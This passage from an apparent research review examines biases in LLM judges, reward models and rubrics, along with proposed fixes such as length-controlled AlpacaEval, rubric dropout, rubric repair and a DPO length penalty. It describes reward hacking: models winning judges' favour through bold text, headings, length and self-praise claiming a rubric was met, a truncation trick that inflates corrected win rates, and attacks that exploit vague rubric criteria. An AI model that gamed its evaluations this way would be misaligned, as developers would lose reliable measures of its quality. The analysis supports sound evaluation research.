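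The preference for bold text also depended on the length of the conversation. In the full analysis, bold text raised the odds by 15.8 percent when users voted after one exchange and by 3.1 percent when they voted after several. Perhaps formatting matters less once users know more about each model. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may have asked different questions or applied different standards.

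### Votes as a standard for judges

Vote data provide little direct evidence about revision pipelines. The voters are people rather than automated judges, and the models differ in knowledge, reasoning and training as well as in style. Few of the answers are known to come from models trained on rewrites, so a model that uses many headings could have learned to do so from human examples or from a reward model.

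The votes still matter because developers use them to decide whether to trust a judge. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, argued for using GPT-4 as a judge by showing that it agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time.

As with reward models tested on human choices, agreement with human votes can't reveal a bias that people share. It can also fail to show that a judge's preference is much stronger than the voters'. If the 11 percent estimate from Compar:IA is the true effect, voters choosing between two answers that differ only in the amount of bold text pick the bolder one 52.6 percent of the time. A judge that always picks the bolder answer agrees with 52.6 percent of the votes, while a judge that ignores formatting and guesses agrees with 50 percent. The first judge scores slightly higher, although a model trained against it would get a strong and consistent reward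 for bold text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo came close to always picking the bolder answer.

Human votes are more useful for finding LLM judges' biases that people do not share. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70 percent more often than people prefer those answers. People have no obvious reason to favor an answer because a particular model wrote it, so they are a reasonable comparison group for this bias.

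### Résumés written and screened by language models

In hiring, one model may both rewrite a text and judge it, because applicants use language models to improve their résumés and employers use them to screen applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 32 to 84 words, the middle half of the range for human summaries. The same model then compared the new summary with the original, in random order, and picked the stronger one.

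The researchers measured bias as the share of pairs in which the model picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the human one. After adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features, they found a bias of 82 percentage points for GPT-4o, 79 for Llama 3.3 70B and 72 for DeepSeek-V3. A bias of 82 points means that GPT-4o chose its own summary in 91 percent of pairs. Much smaller models had less bias or none.

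In a second version of the experiment, closer to a revision pipeline, the models had to improve the clarity and wording of the existing summary while preserving the applicant's qualifications. The bias was generally smaller, but for some models it was still above 90 points, so they chose their own revision at least 95 percent of the time. In a pipeline like Refine-n-Judge, where the reviser also decides whether to keep the rewrite, such a model would accept almost everything it wrote.

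The revised summaries may often have been the better ones. Xu and colleagues cite a separate study in which algorithmic writing help improved applicants' résumés and increased hiring. To check whether the summaries that models preferred were better, they had people compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek still chose their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human version. This is better evidence of bias than the regression, but only three annotators, with 30 pairs each, compared each model's summaries with human ones.

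"Self-preference" may also be too narrow a term for this result, since GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's summaries over its own by 39 points. Much of its preference for its own summaries over human ones could therefore come from a general preference for machine-written prose, as with the creativity scorers.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds for each. In every round, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés. These came from five applicants, each with one version that had a human-written summary and one that had the model's. On average, résumés with the model's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. It would probably be smaller in a real pool, where applicants also differ in qualifications, because each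 résumé in the simulation competed against another that differed only in its summary.

The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the models not to consider whether a person or an AI wrote the summaries reduced the bias from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. A majority vote with two very small Llama models reduced the bias more, to between 23 and 30 points. But replacing the small models with two coin flips would cut GPT-4o's bias to 41 points. The coin flips would also halve any advantage GPT-4o had in recognizing the better summary, so a lower bias doesn't mean the panel chooses better.

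## Tests of proposed corrections

A correction can lower a judge's bias without improving its choices. For example, using the coin flips would reduce GPT-4o's preference for its own résumé summaries without helping it pick better ones. A good test therefore measures both bias and the quality of the choices. Ideally, it also includes training a model against the corrected judge, since this may expose weaknesses that a fixed set of texts doesn't.

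### Adjusting the score

The best-known correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its results afterward. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own answers. For each pair, it gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fit this regression to the judge's verdicts:

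$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the model and the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The weight $\phi_m$ measures how much length helps the model. Because tanh levels off, each extra word counts for less as the difference grows. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of instruction $x$. Dubois and colleagues get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions. Arena's style control makes a similar adjustment to human votes.

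Suppose a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, its length weight is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. On an instruction where the last term is zero, length adds $0.8 \times \tanh(1)$, or 0.61, and the predicted win rate is 55 percent. If its answers were the same length as the baseline's, the predicted win rate would be 40 percent.

To test the correction, the researchers had six models answer normally, as concisely as possible, and in as much detail as possible. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9 percent when it was concise and 64.3 percent when it was detailed. After the correction, the figures were 41.9 and 51.6 percent. Other models benefited less. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap between concise and detailed answers was 5.4 points before the correction and 6.2 after it, although the second gap is smaller relative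 to the model's higher corrected win rate. Some penalty for concise answers may be fair, because they can leave out what the user needs.

The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to Arena's. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so the typical difference between a model's places in the two rankings fell from about 3.8 to 2.2. The improvement was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

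Closer agreement with Arena doesn't prove that the corrected score is unbiased. Arena's voters also favored longer answers, and its ranking did not yet adjust for length. If GPT-4 Turbo's preference for length was stronger than theirs, weakening it would improve agreement until the two preferences matched, but removing it completely could make agreement worse. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may pay more attention to surface features than to accuracy.

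The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the best ones of about the same length as the baseline's. The short answers would lose, but the regression would attribute the losses to their length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent and the corrected one 25.9 percent. Adding a penalty for large length weights lowered the corrected figure to 12.2 percent. The table compares this final version with two simpler corrections.

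| Method | Correlation with Arena | Variation between concise, normal and detailed answers | Gain from cutting answers short (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression on length | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing the win rate by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers could use the regression in training, but they did not test this. The length weight comes from answers the model has already written, so it could become outdated as training changes the model.

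### Changing how the judge works

Telling a judge to ignore style is easy, but the effect varies a lot between models. Ji and colleagues found that prompting hardly helped the judges of research ideas they tested. In the résumé experiment, telling the judges to disregard who wrote the summaries reduced Llama's bias far more than GPT-4o's.

Examples can work better than instructions, but the judge may still favor machine-written text. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* combines five datasets in which people, mostly experts, chose the better-written of two texts. GPT-4o agreed with them 40.9 percent of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. With five examples in its prompt, it agreed 54.3 percent of the time, and adding more did not help. On one dataset pairing human writing with machine-written imitations, the examples raised agreement from 7.5 to 39.5 percent, so GPT-4o still chose the imitation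 in about 60 percent of pairs.

Another approach is to have a model rewrite both answers in the same plain style before the judge compares them. In the linear model, this makes $T$ the same for both answers, so the bonus $bT$ cancels out for any $b$. Developers don't have to know which features raise the judge's scores. In the creativity experiment, rewording the machine-written ideas removed nearly half of their lead over human ones.

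The rewriter must preserve each answer's substance. Given the decorated answer about the €50 coat, it might correct the wrong price, and the judge would then credit the answer with a price it never gave. When Ji and colleagues had research ideas restyled, annotators found that 93 percent kept their substance. At that rate, if the failures are independent, rewriting a pair of answers would change the substance of at least one about 14 percent of the time. Rewriting may also erase a real difference in clarity. In training, a model could no longer earn points for headings, but it might learn to write vague answers that the rewriter improves.

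Developers can also train the judge to disregard style. Suppose a reward model learns from pairs that differ only in their headings, and the version with headings is marked as preferred half the time. If $d$ is the reward it gives for headings, the average loss on these pairs is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $d = 0$. If the plain version were always preferred, the loss would keep falling as $d$ became more negative, and the reward model would learn to penalize headings instead of ignoring them.

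Training a judge out of a bias may not take many training pairs, since Zhang and colleagues created a strong preference for bold text with about 500. But correcting some biases can strengthen others, as the bias toward lists grew stronger in OffsetBias. Ji and colleagues' style extractor also had mixed effects.

Dubois and colleagues cite a related method in which a reward model predicts an answer's length as well as its quality, and training separates the two predictions. The method requires access to the judge's parameters, which developers don't have when they use another company's model. They can still start a fresh conversation for every score, or make the judge solve a problem before it compares answers, but neither step directly removes a preference for style.

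### Rubric Dropout

A rubric gives a model the same targets at every training step. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting in neural networks, randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that the rest can't depend on them. Yang and colleagues applied the idea to rubrics by leaving a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria out of the reward at each step, while always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable.

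Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and five drop out at each step. An answer that beats another only on the criterion "well-organized" keeps its lead in half of the steps. An answer ahead on five criteria loses its lead only when all five drop out, once in 252 steps. GRPO rescales whatever lead is left, so with only two answers to compare, training rewards the broad improvement about twice as often as the narrow one. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why dropout might work, but they don't consider it proven.

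The table shows how the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers late in training (steps 400 to 600). The last column gives the highest score that ordinary training reached at any point.

| Model size and questions | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
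| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, ordinary training would have done better if the researchers had stopped it at its peak. The peaks are slightly too high because each is the highest of about 30 measurements, but luck is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 points or more on science questions. But finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used in training, and here the better judge cost 20 times as much.

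The gains on medical questions are small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues twice trained the 4B medical model with 50 percent dropout. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. The 8B model's gain of 7 points on science questions is more convincing, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria all ask for good organization and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. They report that this raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, is measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. The stronger run beat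 both runs with grouped criteria.

### Better criteria

Dropout doesn't make a vague criterion clearer. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a store that accepts electronics returns for 30 days and a fluent answer that puts the limit at 60. A judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may still score that answer highly.

Roy and colleagues look for such weaknesses by having a model attack each criterion with answers that should score well but defeat its purpose. A separate model, which sees neither the score nor the plan of attack, decides whether each high-scoring answer is a real exploit. Another model then revises the criterion, for example by listing things that should earn no credit or by capping the score. These revisions lowered the share of successful attacks from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while agreement between judges barely changed.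 The researchers also found that high agreement between judges does not mean a rubric is hard to exploit.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used attacks to find missing criteria in rubrics as well as vague ones. One rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. After up to seven rounds of attack and repair, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in a single step.

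The team also used the repaired rubrics in reinforcement learning, where they outperformed other rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs. But a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the faults and repaired the rubrics. If it was wrong about something, it could miss the same error in an answer, or even write a criterion that rewarded the error.

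Criteria can also subtract points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends negative criteria, called "pitfalls", for common or dangerous errors, and more weight for factual correctness than for stylistic clarity. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied gave little weight to avoiding errors. A small penalty may not discourage padding. If an extra paragraph is likely to earn 3 points for mentioning a required fact and lose 1 for padding, a model still gains by adding it.

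Moonshot AI used two narrow rules of this kind when it trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025. For open-ended requests, the model compared its own answers with each other, and those comparisons supplied the reward. One rule prohibited opening with praise for the user or the question. The other prohibited explaining why the answer was good or how it met the request. The second rule addresses the trick in *OPD Before RL*, where a small model earned full marks for an answer that claimed to meet the rubric.

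Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria may favor confident-sounding answers even to ambiguous questions, because they discourage disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favor a single clear recommendation. Kimi K2 may therefore sometimes sound more certain than it should. A correction for flattery and self-praise may have encouraged another surface feature, a confident tone. Rules against particular phrases also have the same weakness as the BABEL detector, which recognizes only one known trick.

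A more general approach is to require the judge to give evidence. One set of instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026) tells the judge to require "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap" and to give specific evidence for each verdict. When the judge in *OPD Before RL* had to quote the text that earned each point, the average score fell by about half, but the judge applied this standard only after training. A model trained against this standard could learn to include sentences that are easy to quote. Quoting a statement also doesn't show that it is true.

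### Length in preference training

Developers can also try to keep a bias out of the training data. If the two answers in every preference pair are equally long, the pairs contain no direct evidence that longer is better. But the answers may still differ in headings or tone, and matching them by length excludes every pair in which the better answer was longer because it contained more information.

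Preference training can make a model's answers longer even if the preferred answers in the data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations in which the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. After ordinary DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. The lengths in the data were similar only on average, so the result doesn't rule out that matching them exactly within each pair would prevent the growth. Answers also grew in most of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' runs, despite their limit on changes in length.

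Park and colleagues instead added a length term to the DPO loss. With $|y|$ as the length of an answer in tokens, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\log g(y_w) - \log g(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\Big).$$

If the preferred answer is longer, the new term is positive and lowers the loss from the start of training, so the pair has less influence on the model. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the initial loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 1.31 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The pair with the shorter preferred answer initially changes the model's probabilities about 2.7 times as strongly.

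The length term made answers much shorter, both in conversation and in summaries of Reddit posts, without significantly changing their win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred them to the answers humans had preferred in the data. Ordinary DPO can also produce shorter answers if a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point. At the same average length, the length term gave a higher win rate than these DPO runs, by up to about 20 points for conversations and 15 for summaries.

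GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so its verdicts probably don't overstate the benefit of the shorter ones. But it was the only judge of quality, and it rated just 256 answers per model, which leaves a margin of error of about 6 points.

A preference for length also persisted in the trained models. DPO implies a reward, $\beta \log g(y)$, for any answer $y$. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the reward's variation on answers the models wrote themselves, even in models trained with the length term.

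Park and colleagues note that the method needs a feature that can be written as an explicit penalty, such as a token count, and may not prevent other kinds of exploitation. The later experiments on over-optimization in DPO support this warning, since quality declined even with a length correction.

### Rewards from expert edits

One proposed correction is to train a reward model on experts' edits so that it learns the experts' preferences. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* used 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, typically to remove clichés, ornate phrases and needless explanation, and trained a reward model to score each edited version above its draft. The model's choices matched people's 74.3 percent of the time on average across five datasets.

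This reward model could score well partly by recognizing text that sounds machine-written. A commercial AI detector, which doesn't measure quality, scored 65.0 percent on the same test. But when both passages were written by humans, the reward model picked the better one 67.3 percent of the time and the detector only 47.3 percent, so the reward model must have learned something else about good writing. On votes from Arena, the reward model did no better than guessing, which may mean that the public and professional writers have different tastes, or that the votes contain a lot of random error.

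The researchers then used the reward model to choose among revisions. Language models wrote 100 drafts, and fine-tuned versions of the same models produced 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random edited version and the edited version with the highest reward. The average ranks were 2.26 for the drafts, 2.09 for the random edits and 1.58 for the top-scoring ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from selection rather than revision. The random edits may slightly overstate the benefit of revision, because the researchers had already discarded versions that scored below the draft.

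This is one of the few tests in which independent experts judged text that a corrected reward had selected. But picking the best of 20 versions is a much milder test of the reward than reinforcement learning, which can search for weaknesses over hundreds of steps. The reward also measures prose quality without checking facts, so a polished paragraph with a false claim could still score well.

### Checks outside the judge

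Ground-truth checks on questions kept out of training can reveal that a judge is biased, but they don't correct the bias. Answer keys and program tests take almost no effort to apply once they exist, but they don't cover most of what people ask assistants to write. A check also becomes less useful if developers use it to choose which version of a model to keep, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did when they reported their best checkpoint.

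Expert ratings cover more kinds of writing but are expensive. The professional writers received $100 for ranking ten sets of three texts. At three rankings per set, evaluating 100 sets cost about $3,000. At the same rate, rating every answer once in a training run with 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would cost more than $50,000. Experts can therefore check samples from a training run, but they can't practically supply its reward. Without enough time and the right material, they may also accept well-argued mistakes, as the readers did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

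Moonshot tried to make exact checks useful for a wider range of tasks. It kept updating the part of Kimi K2 that judges answers with results from tasks that have checkable answers, and also used it to judge creative writing and other open-ended work. This assumes that skill at judging one kind of task carries over to the other. Skywork-Reward, a general reward model, gives some reason for doubt. It was right 93 percent of the time on a standard test of reward models, but only 60.5 percent on the writing comparisons in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*

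### The corrections compared

Several of these corrections have been evaluated only on fixed texts, where no model had a chance to adapt to them.

| Correction | Bias it targets | Tested under optimization? | What remained or took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score:** regression on length | Length | No, but tested with prompts for length and deliberate cheating | Cutting answers short raised the score by 8.5 points |
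| **Judge:** instructions or examples | Style and authorship | No | GPT-4o still chose machine-written text over human writing in about 60% of pairs |
| **Judge:** rewriting both answers in one style | Any style the rewriter removes | No | Just over half of the machine-written ideas' lead in creativity |
| **Judge:** training against known biases | Selected features | No | OffsetBias favored lists more |
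| **Rubric:** dropout | Reliance on a few criteria | Yes, reinforcement learning | Quality still declined, but more slowly |
| **Rubric:** rewriting vague criteria | Credit for exploits | Only attacks by another model | 36% of attacks still succeeded |
| **Rubric:** adding missing criteria | Unchecked errors | Yes, reinforcement learning | Errors the repairing model can't recognize |
| **Rubric:** Kimi K2's rules | Opening praise and self-justification | Used in reinforcement learning | Possibly a more confident tone |
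| **Rubric:** quoted evidence | Claims of compliance | No, applied after training | Quotable statements may be false |
| **Objective:** length term in DPO | Length | Yes, preference training | The implied reward still depended on length |
| **Data:** expert edits | Clichés and ornate prose | Partly, by picking the best of 20 | Factual errors |
| **Outside checks** | Any bias the check doesn't share | Yes, in several training experiments | Whatever the check doesn't cover |
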